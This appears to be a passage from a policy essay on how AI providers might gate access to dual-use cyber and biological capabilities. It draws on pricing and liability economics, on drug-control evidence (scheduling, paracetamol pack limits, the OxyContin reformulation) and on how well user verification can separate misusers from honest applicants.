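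Cooter also argued that people respond differently to prices and sanctions. If a price rises slightly, people who were barely willing to pay it stop paying. A sanction imposes an abrupt penalty at the line between what is allowed and what isn't, so most people stay clear of the line and care more about where it is than about the exact size of the penalty. This gives AI providers a reason to draw the line clearly, since a tester who can't tell whether a technique is allowed may avoid it even if the provider would have permitted it.

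A different argument for prices comes from pollution. A regulator who doesn't know what it will cost firms to clean up can set a tax, which leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, or a cap, which leaves the cost uncertain. Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when each is better, and Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates the result. The cap wins if the benefit of each further cut in pollution changes more steeply than its cost does, and the tax wins if the cost changes more steeply. With straight-line curves, the tax's expected advantage is

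σ² · (k − g) / (2k²)

where k is the slope of the marginal cost of cleaning up, g is the slope of its marginal benefit (ignoring the minus sign) and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs.

Misuse can fit either case. If the first criminal to get an exploit passes it to everyone else, keeping it from the first criminal matters much more than keeping it from the eleventh, so a strict limit is better. If ten unconnected thieves each steal $5 million, the harm curve is flat and the formula favours a price. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that a tax can be better even when the harm curve is steep, as long as the tax rises with the harm.

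Unlike a pollution tax, which charges for the harm itself, an access fee charges everyone who seeks access. In the example with 10 misusers, 100,000 of the 100,010 people facing the fee do no harm. A provider that could send a $5 million bill for each attack would have an excellent deterrent at no cost to defenders. But if it could recognise attacks reliably enough to bill for them, it could block them instead.

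### People who can't pay for the harm they cause

Making misusers pay damages afterwards often fails to deter them, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. If an injurer has assets y, causes harm h and has a probability p of having to pay, the expected penalty is p times the smaller of y and h.

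Suppose someone with $30,000 causes $5 million of harm and has a 5 percent chance (an invented probability) of having to pay for it. Their expected penalty is $1,500, but it would be $250,000 if they could pay in full. Shavell's model is about accidents, and deliberate crime is even harder to deter this way because the criminal also profits and can hide the proceeds.

One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, which Shavell calls "undiscriminating in whom it excludes". A chemical plant might have expected accident losses of only $100,000 because serious accidents are rare, but a $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who have less than that and would gladly pay the $100,000. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) repeats the warning about parties with few assets. An AI provider that demanded proof of wealth might admit a successful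 ransomware gang and would shut out many independent researchers and small utilities.

A refundable deposit would probably separate honest users from misusers better than a fee, because its cost depends on the user's behavior. Suppose the provider holds $10,000 for a year and keeps it if it detects misuse. An honest user gives up perhaps $500 in interest, while a misuser with an even chance of detection expects to lose $5,000. The misuser's expected cost is about ten times the honest user's, a much higher ratio than any fee can offer. However, many small users couldn't afford the deposit, and an expected loss of $5,000 won't deter someone who expects to steal far more.

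Compulsory insurance can make people more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take, and less careful if it can't. Requiring it for AI access might encourage approved firms to protect their accounts from thieves. Anthropic currently regulates this directly by requiring organisations with Red Team Access to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Such rules mainly make honest firms safer, since a dishonest firm can attest to the same things.

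Shavell also considers making a third party liable, which helps if that party has assets and can control the injurer. An employer fits this description, and the AI provider might too. Surnow says it is unsettled whether providers are liable for what people do with their models. The remaining option is prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose, but only if the authorities can find and arrest them.

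### What an attack costs and earns

The claim that misusers barely respond to price is plausible if an attack earns far more than the AI used in it costs. Recent figures for that cost are very low. IT-Online reports a study by the security firms Wiz and Irregular in which AI agents carried out sophisticated attacks for under $50 in model costs. The same work would traditionally have needed a human team costing about $100,000. *The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) describes a report by Quantro Security in which agents built working demonstrations of 2,183 out of 3,029 known software flaws, at a median cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes.

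These are only computing costs, and Quantro chose flaws that were easy to reproduce in a test environment. A real attacker also has to find a victim, get past its other defences, collect the money and launder it. AI can do some of that work, but an attacker's total costs will usually be well above $50.

The additional costs strengthen the case that access fees have little effect, because they make the AI bill a smaller part of the total. An extortionist with a 1 percent chance of collecting a ransom the size of Colonial's, $4.4 million, would have an expected return of $44,000. If the provider multiplied a $50 model bill by ten, the extra $450 would take about 1 percent of that return. If legitimate users would pay at most $2,000 for access and the extortionist's other costs were small, any fee between $2,000 and roughly $44,000 would leave the extortionist as the only customer.

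Some evidence suggests that attackers value these capabilities more than defenders do. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that before language models, offensive buyers paid the highest visible prices for exploits because they could turn scarce exploits directly into money. A defender who fixes a flaw prevents a loss, often somebody else's, and receives no comparable payment. Surnow warns that smaller organisations may not be able to afford the tokens and staff they need to use advanced models for defence.

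Cryptocurrency scammers already buy AI tools. The analysis firm Chainalysis identified known scammers who had paid AI vendors over a blockchain, according to Investment Executive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scams linked to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without such links. The linked scams also made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*.

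The Chainalysis figures show that some misusers earn enough to pay for almost any ordinary subscription. AI may not have caused the higher takings, since bigger and better-organised gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools. Chainalysis also didn't observe what scammers do when the price goes up, so their price elasticity is still a guess.

One experiment suggests that a higher cost could deter some attackers. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested in simulation whether AI agents could profitably rob smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. In October 2025 they ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 in total. Running it on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so the average profit was $109 per exploit.

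A price increase of just over 6 percent would have eliminated that profit. An attacker who tries thousands of unpromising targets pays for every failure, and so may be very sensitive to price.

The effect might not have lasted long, though. Xiao and colleagues found that each new generation of Claude models, about two months apart, needed 22 percent fewer tokens to produce a successful exploit. At that rate, efficiency gains would cancel a 6 percent price increase in about two weeks and a doubling in less than six months. Attackers can also skip contracts unlikely to have a flaw, which the researchers did only crudely.

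The rewards were also very uneven. On a separate set of contracts that real attackers had already robbed, agents produced exploits worth up to $4.6 million, and two flaws accounted for 92 percent of that value. A higher price would have discouraged the sweep for small flaws long before it discouraged attacks on those two contracts.

### Where AI access already has a price

Providers charge for most heavy use of their best models, so users already face a small financial barrier. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program isn't available on its free plan. Individuals can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription, while Red Team and Specialized Access require an enterprise plan or an account that pays for API use. Customers can also apply through a linked cloud account. Paying only makes someone eligible to apply, and Anthropic then runs checks to decide whether to grant access.

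Other companies sell security testing directly. Penligent's *AI Pentesting Cost in 2026* (2026) lists a professional plan at $99.90 a month with 13,000 usage credits, as of 25 November. A one-time trial top-up of 2,000 credits costs $19.90 but doesn't unlock the professional features.

A subscription and a usage charge deter different people. The subscription costs the same whether the customer sends ten requests or ten thousand, so it mostly deters occasional users, including students and volunteers. A usage charge rises with every request, so it deters people who make many attempts for a small return on each the most, including spammers but also defenders checking a large body of old code.

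### The abuse that a price can reduce

Cost has probably prevented a great deal of crime. In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda gives a model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Suppose a flaw in an obscure program would bring in $200 from each of 50 victims, or $10,000 in total. Exploiting it would lose money if it took a $100,000 team, but would be very profitable if an AI agent could do it for $50.

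Some organisations have got by with weak security because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that firms with old software and few security staff may have reasonably counted on this, and that AI will expose them to more attackers more often. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* argues that criminals have not heavily exploited most stolen data because profiting from it was too much work. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) concludes that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully when an agent can probe a system for a few dollars.

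The best argument for putting a price on access is that if falling costs bring in new attackers, raising costs should keep some of them out. This is true for at least some misuse. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that attacks with a low success rate are still profitable when attackers can make huge numbers of them, particularly as models become cheaper to run. Adding a few cents to each attempt could make those attacks unprofitable.

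Casual misusers may be easier still to discourage. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds. A specialist at the security firm Sysdig said someone with no ransomware skills could do something similar. Axios also reports that many early AI-assisted attackers make basic mistakes, such as leaving their prompts in the malware. Someone with so little experience and commitment might well give up if they had to pay in advance or fill out a long form.

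A wait could similarly stop someone who acts on impulse. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would give an angry former employee time to calm down. It would also delay a company responding to a break-in, so whom the wait deters still depends on which group is in more of a hurry.

The value of these effects depends on how much of the harm comes from casual and high-volume abuse. Suppose the earlier example also includes 1,000 casual misusers who each cause $5,000 of harm, and a small fee deters 60 percent of them, 1 percent of legitimate users and none of the 10 serious misusers. These figures are also invented. The fee prevents $3 million of harm and destroys $2 million of benefit, so it is worth having, but it reduces total harm only from $55 million to $52 million.

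The fee in this example is also far too small to restore the old deterrent to hacking. The provider would have to raise the $50 model bill about 200-fold to make the $10,000 attack on the obscure program unprofitable again. Most of the old deterrent was the cost of skilled labour, which fell on attackers who had to build an exploit, not on every customer of a general-purpose tool.

Weitzman notes that combining a price with limits on quantity can work better than either alone. A provider could charge unverified users for each request to discourage large-scale abuse, and use verification to control access to the capabilities that could cause the worst harm. It could then waive or reduce the charge for verified defenders, so that the charge falls mainly on people it knows nothing about. OpenAI's subsidies for defenders of essential services already do part of this. The discount would make the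 price much better at deterring the right people, but that improvement would depend entirely on verification, since a misuser who passed it would get the discount too.

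## How medicine controls drugs that people misuse

American law controls who may make, prescribe, sell and possess drugs that people misuse, no matter who pays for the prescription. Copayments play almost no part in controlling them. If a plan raised the copayment on a generic painkiller from $12 to $66, every patient in pain would pay $54 more, but someone who resold the 30 tablets at $20 each (an invented price) would still collect $600.

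### Schedules and registration

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules by how likely people are to abuse them, how severe a dependence they cause and whether they have an accepted medical use. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin. Schedule II holds drugs that doctors prescribe despite a high risk of abuse, including the opioid painkillers oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl. The risk decreases from Schedule II to Schedule V, which includes some cough medicines containing a little codeine.

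A drug's schedule affects how patients can get it. A pharmacy can't refill a Schedule II prescription, so the patient needs a new one each time. Prescriptions for drugs in Schedules III and IV allow up to five refills within six months.

Doctors, pharmacies, manufacturers and distributors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can revoke their registration. Patients don't register, and the law relies on the doctor to examine them and on the pharmacist to question a suspicious prescription. Both can lose their livelihoods if they knowingly supply misusers. Manufacturers and distributors also report their shipments, so the DEA can track the most dangerous drugs from the factory to the pharmacy.

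These controls depend on professionals' judgement. Oxycodone was in Schedule II throughout the 2000s, yet sales per person nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2010, according to *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021). Purdue Pharma, which made the best-known brand, OxyContin, had played down the risk of addiction in its marketing to doctors. It pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about that risk.

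### Danger and price are separate scales

Generic oxycodone can be in a plan's cheapest tier because it costs little, and in Schedule II because it is addictive. These are typical positions, although each plan sets its own tiers:

| | Low formulary tier | High formulary tier |
|---|---|---|
| Not a controlled substance | Generic statin | Specialty drug for multiple sclerosis |
| Schedule II | Generic oxycodone | Brand-name OxyContin |

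A drug's legal schedule can change without its formulary tier changing. In 2014 the DEA moved products containing hydrocodone, a common opioid, from Schedule III to Schedule II (*Kratom Use Within the Context of the Evolving Opioid Crisis*). Patients could no longer get refills, but the change did not require insurance plans to charge them more.

Many plans also try to limit misuse by setting quantity limits on opioids or requiring prior authorization. Some state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, restrict a patient suspected of misuse to one doctor or pharmacy. But a plan has records only of the claims it receives, so it can miss misuse by patients who pay cash.

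Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers resemble the drug schedules more than formulary tiers, because the companies also set their conditions according to danger. Evidence on how drug controls affect misuse is therefore more relevant to AI access tiers than evidence on copayments.

### Restricted programmes and clozapine

Some drugs are too risky for an ordinary prescription even when nobody misuses them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for these drugs. Some programmes only require the manufacturer to provide information or training, while the strictest ones control every sale.

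Until 2025 clozapine, an antipsychotic for severe schizophrenia, had one of the strictest. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that leaves the patient open to fatal infections. The programme worked like this:

1. The doctor, the pharmacy and the patient all enrolled.
2. The patient had regular blood tests, as often as weekly at the start of treatment.
3. The doctor reported each white-cell count to the programme.
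4. The pharmacy could dispense the drug only after the doctor had reported the result.

For thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, pregnancy tests take the place of the white-cell count.

Under the Clozapine REMS programme, a pharmacy had to withhold clozapine if a blood test result was missing, even if the patient's blood was healthy. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) describes a long campaign against the programme. On 24 February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part, and on 13 June it formally removed the programme, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025). The risk of neutropenia remained, but the programme was no longer necessary and might prevent patients from getting treatment, according to FDA (2025). The agency still recommends the blood tests and has kept its warnings on the label, but pharmacies can now dispense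 the drug without a result.

The clozapine programme aimed to prevent accidents rather than misuse, so its restrictions burdened only patients and the people treating them. The FDA could remove the restrictions and keep the advice because doctors and patients also want to avoid a fatal infection, but advice alone would not stop someone who wants to cause harm.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

An overdose of paracetamol, a common painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen, can destroy the liver. In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. The limit is very easy to get around, since anyone can visit a second shop.

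Researchers led by Keith Hawton compared deaths in England and Wales after the change with the number expected from earlier trends. They estimated 43 percent fewer deaths from suicide or undetermined intent over the next 11 years, a reduction of 765. Healthcare Leader reports that registrations at liver units fell by 61 percent, which was 482 fewer than expected. Some later papers, including *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, mistakenly apply the liver-unit figure of 61 percent to deaths as well.

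People don't seem to have turned to other methods. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, gives 149 paracetamol suicides in 1997 and 69 in 2009. Total suicides fell from 4,830 to 4,682 over the same period, so suicides by other methods fell from 4,681 to 4,613.

It is less clear how much of the fall in paracetamol deaths was due to the smaller packs. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that the death rate dropped abruptly by 2.69 per million around the time of the change, from a peak of 8.8 per million in 1997. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly, so fewer people may have been taking overdoses of any drug. The government limited aspirin packs too, which could explain the fall in aspirin deaths.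 But antidepressants were available only on prescription, so the pack limits can't have directly reduced those deaths.

Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that readers might understandably find this conclusion puzzling, because average paracetamol deaths had fallen from 212 to 154 a year. The fall is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't answer the point about antidepressants. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* also notes that the benefits did not appear in Scotland, which had the same limits. The smaller packs probably saved lives, but the estimate of 765 may be too high.

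A hurdle this weak could work because many overdoses are impulsive. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, studied 127 mostly young patients who came to one hospital after a paracetamol overdose and found that 77 percent had used tablets already at home. Smaller packs leave fewer tablets at home, so they can reduce the harm even when the person doesn't go to a shop that day.

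Patients who had bought tablets in order to overdose took about twice as many as the other patients, scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent (11 compared with 7) and more often needed the antidote. The pack limit had required at most some extra effort from them. An average of 121 people a year were still dying of paracetamol poisoning when Hawton's results came out. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses but describes them as unlikely to stop people from trying again.

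### Databases and patients who visit several doctors

Someone who regularly misuses opioids may visit several doctors, each of whom thinks they are the only one prescribing. State prescription monitoring programmes record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient, so a doctor can check what other doctors have prescribed before writing a prescription.

NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* explains that some early drug monitoring programmes restricted doctors' access to their data, and that only a small share of doctors used the data even where they could. States then began requiring doctors to check it.

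Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, compared states with different rules to test whether requiring doctors to check the database mattered. Mandatory checks significantly reduced measures of misuse among people with Medicare drug coverage, while databases without a mandate had no effect. Mandates worked better when they required checks in a broad range of circumstances rather than only when doctors were suspicious, which makes sense because a patient who is good at deceiving doctors won't arouse suspicion.

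A mandatory check is far more selective than a copayment. It takes the doctor a few minutes for every patient, but only those with a worrying record are likely to be refused. It can't detect a patient who gets pills from a relative or a dealer, though, and refusing a prescription doesn't treat addiction. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) cites research in which stronger programmes reduced overdose deaths, but also some evidence that people responded by turning to illegal drugs.

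### Limits on cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in some cold medicines, is also used to make the illegal stimulant methamphetamine. American authorities have tried to cut off this supply by targeting large suppliers and limiting what shoppers can buy.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied a federal crackdown in mid-1995 on suppliers of methamphetamine's raw materials. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. So drug users, including those who get arrested, respond when a drug becomes scarce and expensive. But producers recovered quickly, and the price returned to its old level within four months. Most of the other measures had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen months.

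States later moved medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter, limited how much each customer could buy and often required identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that introduced these rules at different times. It estimated that the rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but found no evidence that people consumed less of the drug.

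The likely reason is that small producers depended on pharmacies and large ones did not. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about a state law that required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. The law could reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on methamphetamine prices and warned that production might move to other states.

Closing a laboratory still helps the people who live near it, since laboratories can catch fire and leave poisonous waste. The effect on crime is uncertain. D'Este found that limits on over-the-counter sales reduced crime, by 0.2 to 0.3 percent for each 1 percent fall in the number of laboratories. A 36 percent fall in laboratories would then imply about 7 to 11 percent less crime of the kinds affected. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime after the 1995 crackdown,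 even though it disrupted the drug market much more severely.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin releases oxycodone slowly over 12 hours, so each tablet contains a large dose. People who misused it crushed the original tablet to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush.

Reformulating OxyContin to make the tablets harder to crush was, in principle, an excellent way to deter misuse. Patients who swallowed the tablets whole got the same pain relief, and Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found no large change in what patients paid for oxycodone. The new design hindered only people who wanted to crush the tablets, although some got around it and others could still swallow too many. Self-reported OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014.

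Over the same four years, heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To find out whether the new tablet was responsible, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010. Those rates ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new tablet had pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most misuse.

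Before 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, but afterwards they rose faster where misuse had been common. Each percentage-point reduction in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or about one for every 320 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new OxyContin tablet could explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no effect on total overdose deaths.

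Using monthly data, Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths turned upward in September 2010, one month after the switch. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downward turn at that time, which makes a general crackdown on opioids an unlikely explanation. They concluded that each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

They also divided the states into four groups according to how much oxycodone pharmacies received and how common heroin deaths already were. In the states with high levels of both, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined rose slightly faster than before. In the other three groups, combined deaths grew more slowly. So the same hurdle may have saved lives for a while in places where heroin was hard to find.

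The longer-term results look worse. Powell and Pacula followed deaths until 2017 and found that the states with the most OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. They argue that new customers made the illegal market larger, and that dealers then began mixing cheap fentanyl into heroin and other drugs. They estimate that the new tablet added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, which more than doubled the rate that year. These figures rely on an estimate of what would have happened in a country with no OxyContin misuse. Every state had some, so the 2017 figure in particular is very uncertain.

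### Did the new tablet really cause the heroin deaths?

Zhang and Guth doubt it. Using records of individual shipments, which became public only after *The Washington Post* won a court order, they found that OxyContin made up 3 percent of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or closer to 20 percent after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which people could still crush.

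In cities with high OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone replaced about 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales. Zhang and Guth found that heroin deaths later rose in places with high exposure to generic oxycodone, not in places with high exposure to OxyContin. When they left generics out of the analysis, they got the same result as the earlier studies. They concluded that the new tablet had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or other opioids.

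Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) raised a related doubt in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, using data from West Virginia. A turning point in late 2011, when total shipments of prescription opioids began to fall, fitted the share of overdose deaths involving illegal opioids better than one in August 2010. But the two dates are only a year apart and the study covers a single state, so this is weak evidence against the national studies.

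Powell and Pacula's results still hold when they control for misuse of painkillers in general and when they measure OxyContin supply instead of misuse. Neither check isolates generic oxycodone, so the dispute remains open. Users' accounts support both sides. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 people in treatment, a third of whom said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs. Of these, 70 percent had switched to heroin, and most of the others to another opioid, usually a different form of oxycodone. Only 3 percent of those surveyed had stopped abusing drugs altogether.

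The studies agree that people found substitutes but differ on which one mattered most. The new tablet made one product much harder to misuse, but none of the national studies found that it reduced total overdose deaths.

### Allowing for substitutes

The OxyContin tablet had excellent selection, but selection doesn't take account of what misusers do next. If a hurdle deters a fraction d of N misusers, who would each have caused harm h and now cause harm s by other means, it prevents

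d · N · (h − s)

If misusers give up completely, s is zero. If their alternative is just as harmful, s equals h and the hurdle prevents no harm, however selective it is. If the alternative is worse, s exceeds h and the hurdle adds to the harm. The one-for-one replacement of deaths that Evans and colleagues reported corresponds to s = h, and Powell and Pacula's later results correspond to s > h. The same question arises when an AI provider rejects someone who can use another model.

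The value of s depends heavily on who the misuser is. An impulsive person may not try another method, because the impulse passes before they find one. British suicides by other methods didn't rise after the pack limits, even though other methods were easy to find.

People with an addiction will want the drug again tomorrow, so a short delay does little to stop them. Mandatory database checks can reduce their misuse because each new attempt to get the drug adds to the evidence on record. But unless they also get treatment, they have a strong reason to look for another supply.

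Commercial producers treat a hurdle as a business cost. It closes some small laboratories, but their customers can buy from larger producers, so total harm may hardly change. For producers, s therefore has to include the harm caused by whoever takes over their customers.

Removing a product can stop determined people more effectively than making it slightly harder to get. Between 2005 and 2007 the United Kingdom withdrew co-proxamol, a prescription painkiller that was particularly dangerous in overdose. The systematic review of restrictions on poisons reports that suicides involving co-proxamol were 61 percent lower in 2005–2010 than in 1998–2004, and that total suicides did not rise. But withdrawal also took the drug away from every patient it had helped, so it made sense only because doctors could prescribe other painkillers.

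### When the victim is someone else

The medical evidence mostly concerns people who harm themselves, while cyberattacks and released pathogens harm other people. This difference limits what an AI provider can learn from the evidence.

The paracetamol result is the hardest to transfer to AI. Many people who survive a suicidal crisis no longer want to die once it has passed, so even a short delay can save a life. An extortionist, by contrast, will probably still want money next week. The result applies best to people who would misuse AI on impulse, such as the angry former employee whom a two-day wait might stop.

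Addiction is also a poor model for organised crime. A person in withdrawal may accept almost any substitute, including one that is more likely to kill them, whereas a criminal can compare options and will switch only if the alternative looks profitable. Substitution may therefore be less complete for crime than for opioids, provided that the alternatives are more expensive or less effective.

Methamphetamine producers are a better comparison because they work for profit and harm outsiders. Moore and Pacula point out that much of the harm from drug epidemics falls on people who neither use nor sell drugs. The sales limits closed small laboratories but left the larger suppliers in business, which supports the view that a modest barrier to using an AI model would stop more amateurs than professionals.

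Hurdles can also unexpectedly harm outsiders. If Powell and Pacula are right, the new OxyContin tablet eventually contributed to the deaths of cocaine users who may never have taken OxyContin, because it enlarged the illegal market, where dealers were mixing fentanyl into drugs. Criminals who lose access to a monitored AI service might likewise create demand for unmonitored tools that other criminals then use.

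A partial reduction is also worth less when a single success can be catastrophic. In public health, 43 percent fewer deaths is an excellent result, because each death prevented is a separate gain. But suppose, using invented figures, that ten people each have a 10 percent chance of using an AI model to release a dangerous pathogen. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If a hurdle prevented 43 percent of the attempts, that chance would still be about 45 percent.

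## What verification can establish about a user

Mandatory database checks reduce opioid misuse because they give doctors facts that a patient might hide. An AI company that verifies its users also looks for facts that separate misusers from everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* called the company's first programme of this kind an "identity and trust-based framework". Identity is much easier to check than trustworthiness because governments issue identity documents.

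### Identity, competence, authorization and intent

A provider might want to know four things about an applicant:

- Identity: who the person or organisation is.
- Competence: whether they have the skills for the work.
- Authorization: whether the owner of a system has agreed to this particular job.
- Intent: what they will do with the model's answers.

The evidence that providers ask for varies by tier, but these are the main kinds:

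| Evidence | Identity | Competence | Authorization | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Strong, especially with a live photograph | None | None | None |
| Security certificate | Some, since it names the holder | Good, as of the exam date | None | None |
| Business registration | Shows that the company exists | Little | None | None |
| Signed attestation | The applicant's word | The applicant's word | The applicant's word | The applicant's word, with a penalty for lying |

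A passport is good evidence of identity. Anthropic requires individuals to present the physical document and may ask for a live selfie, so a thief with a photocopy would probably fail the check. But most criminals have passports too, and checking one doesn't show what its holder plans to do.

An attacker can hold a security certification because attackers and testers need the same skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim was true, this person had a record of finding flaws and reporting them properly. In a separate case, a member of an espionage group had interned at a security company.

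Requiring competence could make the admitted users less trustworthy as a group, since it turns away honest beginners and lets in professional criminals. But skilled users can do more good with a powerful model and are less likely to damage a system by accident.

Even someone who signs an honest attestation can misuse the model later. A tester might lose their job, run into debt or accept a bribe. Some applicants may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research and could have honestly signed a statement of peaceful purpose.

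In cybersecurity, authorization can partly substitute for evidence of intent. If a bank agrees to a test of its systems, the test is probably legitimate whatever the tester thinks of the bank. But authorization doesn't rule out misuse, because the tester could keep the exploit and use it on someone else.

Biology has no equivalent of the system's owner. A laboratory can get permission from its institution, but the institution may be the reason for concern. Anthropic's report describes five cases of potentially dangerous biological research, including a grant application for work at a military research institute. The people involved were working scientists, and many could presumably have passed a check of identity and competence. Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm, and it concluded that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work.

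### What a doctor adds

The doctor who writes a prescription is separate from both the patient and the pharmacy, has assessed the patient's need for the drug, and is accountable for the decision. Doctors can't be certain of a patient's intentions, though, and some patients deceive them.

No one in AI access has quite the same role as a prescriber. A certification body tests someone's skills, but it doesn't examine what they want to use the model for, and it normally isn't responsible for what they do afterwards. An attestation is the user's own report, like a patient's account of their pain. The provider decides whom to approve, and it also earns money from the customers it approves.

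The system's owner is the closest equivalent to the doctor, because the owner knows what work the tester is supposed to do and suffers if the tester is a criminal. Anthropic's rules for in-house red teams call for the owner to approve each test, but the applicant, not the owner, confirms that approval. A stricter provider could contact the owner directly before each dangerous job. That would delay honest testers and require the provider to verify the owner's identity, so it probably makes sense only for the most dangerous work.

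### When misusers are rare

Earlier, an imaginary check deterred 90 percent of misusers and 5 percent of legitimate users. Suppose it does this by rejecting them, and that 100,000 honest people and 10 misusers apply:

| | Apply | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Misusers | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Only 9 of the 5,009 people rejected, or about 0.2 percent, are misusers. The check is quite accurate for each kind of applicant, but there are so many honest applicants that it rejects far more of them than misusers. Misusers would make up at least half of those rejected only if the check wrongly rejected no more than 9 of the 100,000 honest applicants.

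A provider should therefore not treat a rejected applicant as a suspected criminal. This also strengthens the case for letting people correct their applications, since nearly everyone who does so will be honest.

The approved group is safer than the original one. Misusers fall from about 1 in 10,000 applicants to 1 in 95,000 approved users. But the one misuser in the table is an average. If each misuser has a 10 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets in is

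1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

This check would work well for a drug plan. If the 10 misusers were patients claiming a $300 drug they didn't need, the check would cut the plan's expected waste from $3,000 to $300. Actual waste might range from nothing in a good year to $600 in a bad one, but neither amount would matter much to the plan.

An AI provider can't average its losses this way when a single misuser could cause a catastrophe, so 65 percent is far too high. To lower it to 10 percent, the check would have to stop about 99 percent of misusers. The chance of a disaster is lower than 65 percent because an approved misuser would still need the skill and materials to succeed. But the provider would be relying on those obstacles much more than on its check.

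If all 10 misusers could apply twice, with an independent 10 percent chance of getting in each time, the chance that at least one gets in would rise to 88 percent. Anthropic, which allows a new application after seven days, can limit this risk by comparing each application with earlier ones, if it recognises the applicant.

The calculation also assumes that each misuser's chance of passing is independent of the others'. If all 10 bought forged documents from the same supplier, they might pass or fail together. The chance that anyone gets in would then be 10 percent, but if one got in, all 10 would.

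### False credentials and stolen access

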